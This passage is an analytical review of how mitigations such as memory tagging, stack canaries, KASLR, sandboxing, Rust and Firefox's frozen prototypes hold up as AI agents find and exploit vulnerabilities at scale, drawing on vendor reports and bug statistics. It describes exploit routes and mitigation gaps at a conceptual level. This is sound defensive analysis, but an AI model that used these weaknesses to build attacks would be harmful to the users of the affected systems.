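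The supply of bugs is easier to document. Going by Apple's notes, the July update alone fixed 15 vulnerabilities that could corrupt or write to kernel memory and six that could reveal its contents. Either count may be too low, since Apple listed the type confusion in Calif's chain only as a crash. The six leaks also matter for KASLR, which depends on keeping kernel addresses secret. In September Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its products. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links that total to a "new normal" of AI-assisted discovery.

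Apple has removed the bugs counted here, so making bugs easier to find also helps defenders. Apple credits the type confusion to four parties besides Calif and its partners. A bug that several groups find within a few months is unlikely to support a lasting attack, and someone would probably have reported this one even if Calif had kept it secret. Apple credits the leak only to Dang, so that bug might have gone unfixed for longer.

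MIE makes each of these fixes more valuable. Without MIE, an attacker who loses one memory-corruption bug can often replace it with another and keep the rest of the chain. MIE forces the attacker to find another of the few bugs that are still exploitable, and the later steps may need rebuilding too. In the inequality V > w·h + r, MIE adds mostly to r by requiring a rarer kind of bug. But these bugs are rare partly because finding one takes hours of searching through useless ones, and agents are making that search cheaper.

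The net effect on attackers depends on how much MIE reduces the number of usable bugs and how much AI increases the number of bugs attackers find. Nobody has measured either well. If MIE makes usable bugs a hundred times rarer and AI lets an attacker find ten times as many bugs, the attacker still ends up with a tenth as many usable bugs as before. If the increase from AI is larger than the reduction from MIE, the defender's advantage disappears unless Apple removes bugs just as fast. On a device without tagging, only the increase in discovery applies.

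## Case reports from AI searches of well-defended software

Controlled experiments mostly start from bugs researchers picked. Since early 2026, AI companies and software makers have also used agents to search the source code of widely used systems for previously unknown bugs and, in some cases, to exploit them. The exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe worked on fully hardened systems. These reports can show how defenses hold or fail in software people depend on, where old code stays in use and settings vary between systems, but not how much a defense contributed, because nobody ran the same searches with the defenses off.

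### Linux: harder from outside than from inside

Mythos Preview found a number of Linux kernel bugs that let an attacker write outside the intended memory, many of them triggerable over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of these bugs into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defenses for this. Nearly a dozen exploit chains did work against Linux, but they all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine and ended in full control of it.

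The difference probably arises because a local attacker can do more than a remote one. A program already on the machine can send the kernel many kinds of requests, influence how the kernel arranges its memory, and read any address it leaks. An attacker on the network can do little except send packets, and a leaked address helps only if it comes back in a reply. KASLR therefore protects better against remote attackers, who have fewer usable leaks. This is an inference, because Carlini and colleagues do not say which layer stopped which attempt.

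In another test, they gave the model a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote exploits for more than half of those, each giving an ordinary user full control. One exploit that needed several bugs took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail require a network-administration right that most hardened machines withhold from ordinary users. That restriction would have stopped both on those machines, although the company says it was also reporting exploits of similar complexity that need no special rights.

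Stronger models have since surpassed both of the April results on unknown bugs. One of the five attack chains in Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) takes over a Linux machine across a network without any user action. Anthropic used an unreleased model and published the result on October 27, less than seven months after reporting that Mythos Preview had failed at remote attacks. This one success shows that the kernel's defenses were not an absolute barrier to remote attackers, but not how often those defenses still hold.

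The change for local attacks is larger. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct kernel flaws in one scan and, for each, built a working exploit that gives full control. This cost about $1,280 per flaw, or $1.2 million in total. Anthropic had reported nearly a dozen such exploits in April. The new count leaves out any bugs that the kernel's defenses made useless, so it is not a success rate. An attacker needs only one of the 948, so the boundary between an ordinary Linux user and an administrator is weak until developers fix nearly all of them and users install the fixes.

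Vendors and those who report such bugs do not always agree on how serious they are. The Linux vendor Red Hat reviewed some of the kernel bugs that Anthropic had reported by April. It classed one as a stability problem, and its products do not include the feature an attacker would need. It rated another moderate, with a kernel crash as the worst outcome, because exploiting the bug has "complex prerequisites". Red Hat also wrote that it was unclear how to trigger the memory error described in the report. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) now rates what appears to be the same bug high and lists it as giving a local user higher privileges. Red Hat's moderate rating 
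depends on how much effort an attack takes, and such ratings become unreliable when AI greatly reduces that effort. Leaving out a feature is a much firmer defense because attackers can't exploit code that isn't in the product.

### FreeBSD: defenses that did not cover the code

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old stack overflow in the network file server of FreeBSD, another operating system common on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control of the machine. According to Carlini and colleagues, this took several hours of scanning hundreds of files, with no human help after the first request. An independent security company had shown that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same bug, but only with human guidance.

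Stack canaries exist to catch this kind of overflow, and FreeBSD compiles its kernel with them. But the compiler setting it used adds a canary only to functions that contain character arrays, because programs often overflow these when handling text. The vulnerable function kept its data in an integer array, so it had no canary. A stronger setting, which protects more functions, was available. FreeBSD also doesn't randomize its kernel's address, so the attacker could find existing code to reuse without an information leak.

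The missing canary probably mattered much more than the missing randomization. Even with Linux-style KASLR, the kernel's position would be far easier to guess than a 56-bit canary, and a wrong guess at either would normally crash the server. A stricter compiler setting could therefore have kept an attacker from using this bug to take over the machine, unless the attacker could also learn the canary or avoid overwriting it.

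The server also rejected requests that did not include a value derived from facts about the machine. An attacker guessing those facts blindly would have faced about 4.3 billion combinations, but in some configurations the server disclosed nearly all of the necessary information to anyone who asked, which left only a few guesses. The value was never designed as a strong secret, and the number of possible combinations was a poor measure of the protection it gave.

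The two accounts of this bug differ on who can exploit it. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone on the internet can take over a vulnerable server without logging in. According to FreeBSD's security notice, a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating, but the notice describes taking over the kernel as possible for an authenticated user. The notice also says that the bug affects only machines with a particular authentication module loaded, so an administrator who does not need the module can avoid the bug by leaving it out.

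Carlini and colleagues admit that, from reading the source code, they might have dismissed the overflow as unexploitable because of stack canaries. FreeBSD did have canaries, but this function was not protected by one. A list of the defenses a product uses is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Defenders need to check which functions in the compiled program have the protection, and whether addresses on the running system really are random. Agents can do much of this tedious work for defenders too, and trying to write an exploit is one way to find gaps that a review of the settings would miss.

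### A virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language

Cloud companies often run different customers' software on the same computer, each in its own virtual machine. A program called a virtual machine monitor keeps these machines apart. It adds a boundary around each customer's operating system, so a customer who takes over their own Linux kernel still cannot reach anyone else's data.

Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption bug in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Carlini and colleagues explain that a monitor has to exchange raw memory addresses with hardware, so some of its code must be exempt from the language's checks. The bug was in such code, and it lets a malicious virtual machine write outside the permitted memory in the monitor's process, which is enough to crash the monitor. The model did not manage to write an exploit that takes over the host computer.

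Carlini and colleagues did not name the product because its developers had not yet fixed the bug. It was probably Firecracker, an open-source monitor written mostly in Rust and released by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The evidence is that AWS published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's April report, describing a matching bug and thanking Anthropic for reporting it.

If it is correct, the attacker faced several limits besides the language. The faulty component is off by default. An attacker needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. AWS also says that none of its services were affected. Since Carlini and colleagues do not say what stopped the model, the failed exploit is weak evidence that the memory-safe language made the bug harder to exploit.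 Once code exempt from the language's rules corrupts memory, those rules give no further protection.

Rust helps earlier, by limiting where such bugs can arise. Programmers mark exempt code with the keyword "unsafe", so both attackers and defenders know where to start searching. A vendor can realistically have agents and experts examine a few marked sections repeatedly, whereas in a C program almost any line that handles memory might contain the same kind of mistake. An error in a marked section can still have effects elsewhere, so a thorough search has to include the surrounding code.

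Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic errors. Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious flaw in gitoxide, a Rust implementation of the version-control tool Git, that lets a malicious repository run commands on a user's machine. The listed cause is command injection, in which a program treats data as a command, so the attack doesn't require memory corruption. As developers switch to memory-safe languages, attackers will probably spend more of their effort on such bugs.

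### Firefox: one route closed

Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to search for bugs in its Firefox browser. Firefox runs web page code in sandboxed processes and leaves sensitive operations to a more privileged parent process. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed process must then find a way into the parent.

One way into Firefox's parent process involved prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Parts of the parent process run as JavaScript, so an attacker who can change a prototype there may also change every object that inherits from it, including objects that privileged code trusts. Zero Day Initiative describes how a researcher used a flaw that allowed this in 2022 to run code in the parent process and so escape the sandbox.

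Mozilla first fixed that particular flaw. Its engineers then froze several basic objects in the JavaScript environment that much of Firefox's privileged code shares, so that later code could not alter them. They called this change, recorded in Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global*, a "structural fix".

Four years later, Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches and saw many attempts to escape by changing prototypes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the frozen prototypes thwarted these attempts. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* makes the stronger claim that freezing the prototypes blocked every attempt. Neither gives a count. The models may have tried this route so often partly because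 public write-ups had made it well known.

Fixing individual bugs would have protected Firefox less reliably than freezing the prototypes. Suppose 20 undiscovered flaws would each let an attacker change a prototype, and Mozilla has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that it fixes all 20 is 12%. Even at 99% per flaw, the chance is 82%, and developers may add new flaws in the next version. An attacker whose effort is nearly free can keep looking for any that remain. Freezing the prototypes prevents attackers from using any of the 20 flaws to change them, even if nobody has found those flaws, and does the same for any that developers add later.

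This kind of fix takes more work at the start. The engineers' first version also applied to browser windows and broke testing code that redefined one of the basic functions. They then limited the freeze to the shared environment, where they had the most control and where changing common objects was already bad practice. They also rated the risk of breaking something else as medium and did not rush the change into an unscheduled release. A structural fix may therefore leave gaps to preserve compatibility, and defenders need to know where they are, as with the gaps in FreeBSD's canaries.

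The freeze also applies only to attacks that follow JavaScript's rules. An attacker who can corrupt the parent process's memory can change an object despite the freeze. Mozilla published 12 of its bug reports. Five concern sandbox escapes or steps toward one, and three of those five involve memory errors in the parent process. The same search that failed on prototypes therefore found other promising routes.

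Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Help Net Security, says Firefox's layered defenses repeatedly kept the model from exploiting vulnerabilities. The logs support the narrower conclusion that one layer stopped one kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. In one unnamed browser, it chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

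Mozilla's search also provides little evidence of how many of the bugs it found could help an attacker take over Firefox despite the browser's other defenses. The company credits Mythos Preview with 271 security bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and rated 180 of them high severity. It usually bases a rating on the type of crash, without building an exploit. When the model was looking for sandbox escapes, Mozilla let it modify the code of the sandboxed process to imitate an attacker who had already taken over that process. A real attacker would first need a separate exploit to take it over. This approach suits a vendor because Mozilla can fix a bug without first proving that someone could exploit it.

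### What Anthropic has published since April

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, so the team withheld nearly all of them. For some, it published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, so that readers could later check that the document had existed in April and had not changed. It promised to publish each document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the bug to the developers.

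Part of the evidence is now public. As of November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. These totals include findings by other Claude models. The dashboard lists about 95 public entries in the main international vulnerability catalog, including the FreeBSD file-server bug, the Firecracker bug, and three bugs that let a local user gain higher privileges, two in Linux and one in FreeBSD.

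The two Linux entries are far fewer than the bugs behind nearly a dozen exploit chains, so outsiders still cannot check most of the April Linux results, including how often the model relied on the same leak. Readers also cannot match the April hashes to the dashboard's without the original documents, because the April hashes are 224 bits long and the dashboard's are 512. In July, Anthropic's April report still showed unrevealed hashes.

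The five attack chains Anthropic published in October fill some of the gaps. Besides the remote attack on Linux, they include one-click attacks on Chrome and Safari, an Android lock-screen bypass, and a remote attack that disrupts Windows. In April, Anthropic had committed to publishing a phone lock-screen bypass and a remote denial-of-service attack on an operating system. The Android and Windows attacks resemble those two, but Anthropic found the October chains with an unreleased research model, so they may be different bugs. The chains are better evidence of what newer models can do than of Mythos Preview's April results.

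The security company VulnCheck examined the dashboard in its early weeks and criticized its slow updates and incomplete attribution. It also found several bugs that seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Another company, AISLE, had found one of these bugs, in OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Such overlaps make the totals a weaker measure of new discoveries, but they are good for defenders, as when several groups reported the same type confusion to Apple.

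The dashboard also reports that outside experts confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. That percentage counts all real bugs, including those already reported and those the developers will probably not fix. It does not measure how many an attacker could exploit with the defenses on. The experts had not reviewed another 31,590 candidates, although Anthropic sent some of them directly to developers.

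### Chosen successes and inconclusive failures

Companies choose which cases to publish, and the selection can mislead in either direction. Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits they could discuss in April were the simplest, since more serious ones were still unfixed, so their public examples probably understated what the model could do. But a company that sells a model has a reason to present its most striking successes, and a browser maker has a reason to point out a defense that worked. Mozilla calls its choice of bug reports "somewhat arbitrary".

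Defenses that work are also easy to miss, because a blocked attempt may leave only a few lines in a log, while a successful exploit leaves a program that someone can run again. Mozilla's engineers learned about the frozen prototypes by reading those logs. If other companies published how many attempts each defense blocked, readers could compare defenses in real products much as ExploitGym compares them in tests.

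A failed search gives only limited reassurance, even against attackers using the same model. If 3,000 independent scans of a program produce no working exploit, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, since a rate that high would produce no successes about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who then ran 10,000 scans would expect ten successes. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20 per scan, so 10,000 scans would cost less than $200,000. Real scans are not independent, because a model that misses a bug once may keep missing it for the same reason. That makes further scans with the same model less productive, but a different model may find the bug on its first attempt.

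In a thousand scans of OpenBSD, the worst bug Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. This might mean that OpenBSD has few bugs that lead to a takeover, or that the model could not recognize or exploit the ones it has. The remote attack on Linux in October shows that the second explanation can be right even after several thousand scans.

A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defense when someone can explain why it failed. Mozilla's engineers know which rule stopped the prototype attacks, can check where the rule applies, and can test it again after each change to Firefox. Nobody has published a similar explanation for the monitor, so its developers can't tell whether a better model would fail for the same reason.

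## Long-run records: safer languages, bug counts and patching speed

Mozilla blocked one kind of attack by freezing Firefox's prototypes, without finding every bug that made the attack possible. Memory-safe languages do the same for most memory corruption. Google tracked Android's vulnerabilities for years as its developers shifted new code to a memory-safe language. Its records cover a whole operating system, but much else about Android also changed in that time.

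### How a language excludes memory bugs

Bounds checks keep a program from going past the end of a block of memory. If code asks for the twelfth item in a list of ten, the program compares the two numbers and stops instead of reading whatever comes after the list. An attacker may still crash the program this way, but can't read or overwrite the neighboring data.

Rust's ownership rules prevent a program from using memory it has already freed, and the compiler enforces them before the program runs. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects a program if a borrower might still be using the data after the owner is gone. It also rejects a program in which one part could change data while another part is reading it. Swift and Java instead track at run time which memory is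 still in use.

None of these protections relies on a secret, so an attacker has nothing to guess or leak. More labor helps the attacker only where the rules don't fully apply, such as in C libraries the program calls or in code programmers have marked "unsafe", like the faulty part of the virtual machine monitor. According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Most of Rust's checks still apply there, and reviewers examine these blocks more closely than other code.

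In 2025 Android's developers nearly released their first memory vulnerability in Rust. CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, could write past the end of a buffer, but they fixed the bug before any public release. Vander Stoep adds that attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo puts guard pages, which no program may access, around large blocks of memory, so this overflow would have crashed the program. A guard page is a hard barrier against such an overflow because it works every time and doesn't depend on a secret. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, though, and Google is still working with manufacturers to make it mandatory.

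### Android's record

Memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, counting code from both Google and outside projects. Vander Stoep published that figure in November, when the year's count was nearly complete.

In Android, the number of memory bugs fell as well as their share of all bugs. The share alone could have fallen just because people found more bugs of other kinds. By September 2024 Google had counted 27 memory bugs for the year and expected 36 in all, continuing a decline it had first reported in 2022. The security company ThreatDown notes that this happened even though the amount of code in unsafe languages kept growing. Google says this is because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and old code becomes safer as people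 find and fix its bugs. If so, a vendor can gain a lot by using a safe language only for new code, without spending decades rewriting everything.

Vander Stoep also compares bugs per line. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, and the CrabbyAVIF bug is the only potential memory vulnerability found in them. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

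Because this rate is based on only one bug, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even 1.1 would be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The comparison has more serious problems than chance:

- Google (2022) gave the C and C++ figure as more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" components, such as those that handle media. Media code has to process complicated files from strangers, so it may have more bugs than the average component, and more people search it.
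- People have searched the C and C++ code for much longer. Some bugs in the newer Rust code may not have had time to surface.
- If new code really has more bugs than old code, the age difference also works against Rust.
- The programmers differ. Many of Google's Android developers now write both languages, but the historical figure includes code from years before that.

These problems could change the ratio greatly, but probably could not explain all of it. If comparable C++ code had only a tenth of the historical vulnerability rate, its rate would still be about 90 times the highest plausible rate for Rust. Unsafe blocks make up 4 percent of the 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities at the historical C and C++ rate. Android's developers had found only one in all of their Rust code.

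The figures predate the AI bug searches of 2026. Agents may have found more bugs in Android's Rust code since then, and they have found many more in C and C++ programs elsewhere.

Rust also seems to save developers time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers and found that reviews of Rust changes took about 25% less time. The developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since adding a new component in Rust can be easier than changing a complicated old one in C++.

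Fewer bugs also make the remaining mitigations more effective, as Vander Stoep points out, because attackers get past mitigations by chaining bugs.

### Is the supply of bugs running out?

Most existing software will stay in C and C++ for years, so its safety depends partly on whether defenders can find bugs faster than developers add them. Firefox has the clearest record of this. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Of those, Claude Mythos Preview found the 271 announced with Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs.

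In May, Mozilla wrote that Firefox still had hidden bugs left to find. Several later releases had far more fixes than a typical month in 2025. The counts for October and November come from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026).

| Period or release | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
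|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 158, October 13 | 77 |
| Firefox 159, October 27 | 167 |
| Firefox 161, November 24 | 110 |

October's two main releases together fixed 244 bugs, about ten times the monthly number in 2025 but well below April's. Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found itself under a few catalog entries. It now publishes a separate advisory for each, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They give no date for the change, so some autumn counts may still treat several bugs as one, and the decline since April may not be real. They also warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, since vendors don't have to list bugs they discover themselves.

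OpenNET also reports that most of the bugs in Firefox 161 involved memory, whereas the share of memory bugs in Android had been falling. The contrast may reflect what agents are good at finding, as well as differences in the code. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that memory corruption is especially easy to confirm, because a checking tool either reports a bad access or doesn't. Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false positives in all. Logic errors have no test that simple, so agents may be eliminating memory bugs faster than other kinds.

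Counts at other large projects have also risen, though unevenly. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 118 vulnerabilities in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026), the blog of the security company ESET. Only 208 of June's were in Microsoft's own products. A single month's count is weak evidence of a trend, because counts can change sharply from one month to the next. Android's update fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*).

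Work on the Linux kernel suggests that many bugs remain. WeLiveSecurity reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University found about 300 kernel vulnerabilities with older GPT models. They raised the total to about 600 by organizing the models' work better, and to about 1,000 by training the models on known vulnerabilities. The gains did not shrink with each improvement, as they should have if the kernel had been running out of bugs. The team was eventually finding bugs faster than it could report them.

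### Old bugs and repeated finds

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer tool curl, uses the age of newly reported vulnerabilities as a test, which is better than counting bugs. Stenberg reasons that if tools could find nearly every bug, only recent ones would soon be left to find, so the age should fall toward zero. In curl it had not started to fall by April, and Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs. Stenberg calls data from one project a very weak basis for statistics, but Mozilla's AI searches also found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old.

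Such finds complicate Google's argument that old code becomes safe with age. The bug records behind that argument come mostly from searches by people and older tools, so they omit bugs that those searches missed, even over 15 years. Agents can now find some of these bugs, so old C and C++ code may be less safe than its few reported bugs suggest.

Duplicate finds also help estimate how many bugs a program has. If two independent searches each find 100 bugs and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 bugs that such searches can find. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. Both estimates tend to be too low, because all searchers find the easy bugs first. Stenberg reports that curl now often gets detailed duplicate reports, which suggests that today's models can find only a limited number of bugs in it. A better model may find others, as happened with the Linux kernel.

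Curl's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for one release according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 9, 2026. By mid-November another 18 were waiting for the next release.

However, few of the latest finds seem dangerous. Anthropic scanned curl in November and reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating 44 low in severity and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In the November 14 newsletter, Stenberg counted five as confirmed vulnerabilities so far and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. Serious bugs may be getting scarce in curl, a small program that many people have searched, though Anthropic had found a high-severity one only weeks before.

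*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier's website, predicts that AI will remove the obvious bugs first but leaves open how many others will remain. How much a mitigation helps depends largely on that number if it works by forcing the attacker to find another bug.

### Finding bugs is easier than fixing them

A bug report protects nobody until a developer fixes the bug and users install the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes, but most open-source projects have far fewer contributors. In October, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described curl's key maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. Stenberg expected no decrease in reports for several months. Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will lose its existing maintainers in April 2027, according to Stenberg's October 16 newsletter. If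 nobody takes over, agents can keep finding bugs in it, but nobody will release fixes.

Since October 26, curl has therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help. Attackers can read these reports too, sometimes before a fix exists. The policy also depends on accurate severity ratings, which can be too low for information leaks. But keeping every report private would not hide the bugs from attackers who run the same models, and would leave all the work to a few tired volunteers.

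Removing code is sometimes easier than fixing it, and it also eliminates any undiscovered bugs in it, even if the code is removed for other reasons. In April, curl dropped support for the old streaming protocol RTMP and turned off two other old features, NTLM and SMB, by default. It has since dropped NTLM entirely.

### From patch to exploit

A patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the bug and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Finding an unknown bug may mean searching millions of lines, but comparing a program before and after a fix narrows the search to the lines that changed. The developers have also confirmed that the bug is real. Agents in ExploitBench had this kind of help, and with the strongest one, each exploited bug cost about $1,400.

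Google's threat intelligence group measures the average time from a patch to the first known attack. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. The average is negative when attacks begin before the patch often enough, or early enough, to outweigh the later ones. For example, if attackers exploit one bug 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days, but prompt patching would still protect against the second attack.

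AI agents probably did little to cause this drop, since most of it came before they could write serious exploits. Kutscher writes that Google does not regard 2025 as a year when AI directly caused breaches. The average also covers only exploited vulnerabilities, which are a small minority.

CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to that list fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. CISA has to learn of an attack before it can list the vulnerability, so the delay depends on how quickly defenders notice and report attacks as well as on how quickly attackers act. Rapid7, which sells security services, also counted 146 newly published serious vulnerabilities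 with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 but still only 0.8% of those published.

Faster exploits make automatic updates more valuable. The table shows how many days a user is exposed to an attacker who starts writing an exploit when the patch comes out. It covers an exploit that takes 22 days to write, which is RAND's median, and one that takes a single day.

| Time to write the exploit | User updates after 1 day | After 14 days | After 30 days |
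|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 0 days exposed | 0 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 0 days exposed | 13 days | 29 days |

When exploits took 22 days, someone who updated every two weeks was as safe from these attackers as someone with automatic updates. That user can be exposed for nearly two weeks after each patch if exploits take a day. More patches make this worse, because each one gives attackers another bug to exploit before the user updates.

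Vendors can also get fixes to users sooner. Firefox releases have been more frequent since September, and Mozilla's list of advisories shows a main release every two weeks in October and November. On that schedule, a finished fix waits an average of one week for the next main release, compared with two weeks on a four-week schedule. Mozilla also keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have the update, although anyone can study the changed code.

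WeLiveSecurity warns that companies trying to keep up with patches may skip testing, and an untested patch can break other software. A company that has to test every patch by hand may fall further behind as the number of patches grows. Updating also doesn't help against an attack that begins before the patch exists.

### Zero-days in real attacks

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. About 35% of them were memory-safety bugs. Google's group had counted 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024, and the total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years.

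These are only the attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 cases in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances at the border of a company's network, is probably too low, because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software. They also expected AI to speed up attacks in 2026, but we can't test that with their count for 2025.

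Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count. Attackers may also have moved to easier targets. Business software and devices accounted for a record 48% of the zero-days, and many of those flaws were simple ones such as command injection, which memory mitigations do not stop.

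The browser sandbox escapes found in 2025 fit the idea that good defenses push attackers elsewhere. According to Charrier and colleagues, each one used a component of the operating system or hardware that the browser depends on, and none relied on a general flaw in the browser's sandbox. A browser maker can't fix all of those components itself.

A mitigation can even raise the number of zero-days. If attackers need three bugs to compromise a phone instead of one, five attacks use 15 bugs instead of five. Mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise to chains of three or more vulnerabilities. Another part came from researchers recovering more complete chains than before, so the number of attacks may not have risen.

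Unlike ExploitGym, yearly totals like these can show whether attackers respond to a defense by changing targets. But they cannot isolate the effect of a single mitigation, because from one year to the next vendors add several defenses, developers write new code, researchers get better at detecting attacks, and attackers change what they are after. A fall in browser attacks could come from any of these changes.

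It would help to compare devices within the same year, such as iPhones with and without memory tagging that run the same version of iOS. If both groups faced similar attackers, a lower rate of successful attacks on the phones with tagging would be decent evidence for tagging and the other defenses that came with the new hardware. But people who expect to be targets may be more likely to buy the newest phone, and there are few known spyware victims to compare.

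### Exploit prices and bug bounties

If cheap labor has made mitigations easier to beat, exploits should cost less to produce, but their prices are a poor way to check this. A seller will not normally accept less than an exploit cost to make, and a buyer will not pay more than it is worth to them, but the price can fall anywhere in between. In RAND's study, labor explained only a small part of exploit prices.

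Advertised exploit prices are even weaker evidence. A broker can offer a large sum to attract attention and then buy nothing at that price, or buy only exploits that meet strict conditions. A price increase may mean that a defense has made exploits scarcer or that a new customer has arrived. Sellers and buyers mostly keep the real terms secret.

Bug bounties, which vendors pay for reports, are more open but depend on the vendor's budget and rules. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, curl's bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. The project ended it on February 1, 2026, because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports. People then sent in more and better reports, even though curl no longer paid for them. The number of reports rose to about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the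 same as before AI. The lower cost of searching for bugs helps explain the change, but nobody could have worked out that cost from the bounty.

Payments also depend on how a vendor judges each report. In *justafewbugs*, independent researcher Li-Yates (2026) describes sending 95 reports to Google's reward program for Android and its own devices within a year and receiving $250 in total. About 95% of the reports came with a working demonstration. Google closed many as duplicates or as not being vulnerabilities, and Li-Yates disputes several of those decisions. Whoever is right, the $250 doesn't measure the work behind the reports or what an attacker might have paid for the bugs.

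A large fall in what buyers pay for the same kind of exploit would be stronger evidence than any advertised price that such exploits are no longer scarce. For now, the cost per working exploit in experiments such as ExploitBench is a more direct measure, although it leaves out the cost of finding a victim and getting in unnoticed.

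## Reported attacks: access limits and detection

An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach the vulnerable program and stay unnoticed long enough to use it. Defenses outside the program make both harder. They control who can log in, which machines can exchange data, which programs may run and what each account may do. Several require something that hours of work don't produce, such as a physical key or a network connection, so they add mostly to r in the inequality V > w·h + r.

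### How access limits stop an attacker

Phishing-resistant login relies on a cryptographic key stored on a device, such as a phone or a USB stick. In FIDO2, the main standard, the device creates a separate key pair for each site address, gives the site the public key and keeps the private key. At each login the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the page the user is really on, and the device signs both with the private key for that address. A fake login page has a different address, so the device has no key for it and can't produce a signature the real site would accept, however convincing the message that brought the user there. A one-time code lacks this protection because a user can type it into the fake page.

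Attackers can still get around the key. After a login, most sites give the browser a token, a string that shows the user has logged in. An attacker who copies the token doesn't need the key. Programs that connect to other programs often use only tokens. Some companies still accept a password alone in an old app, or reset an account after a phone call.

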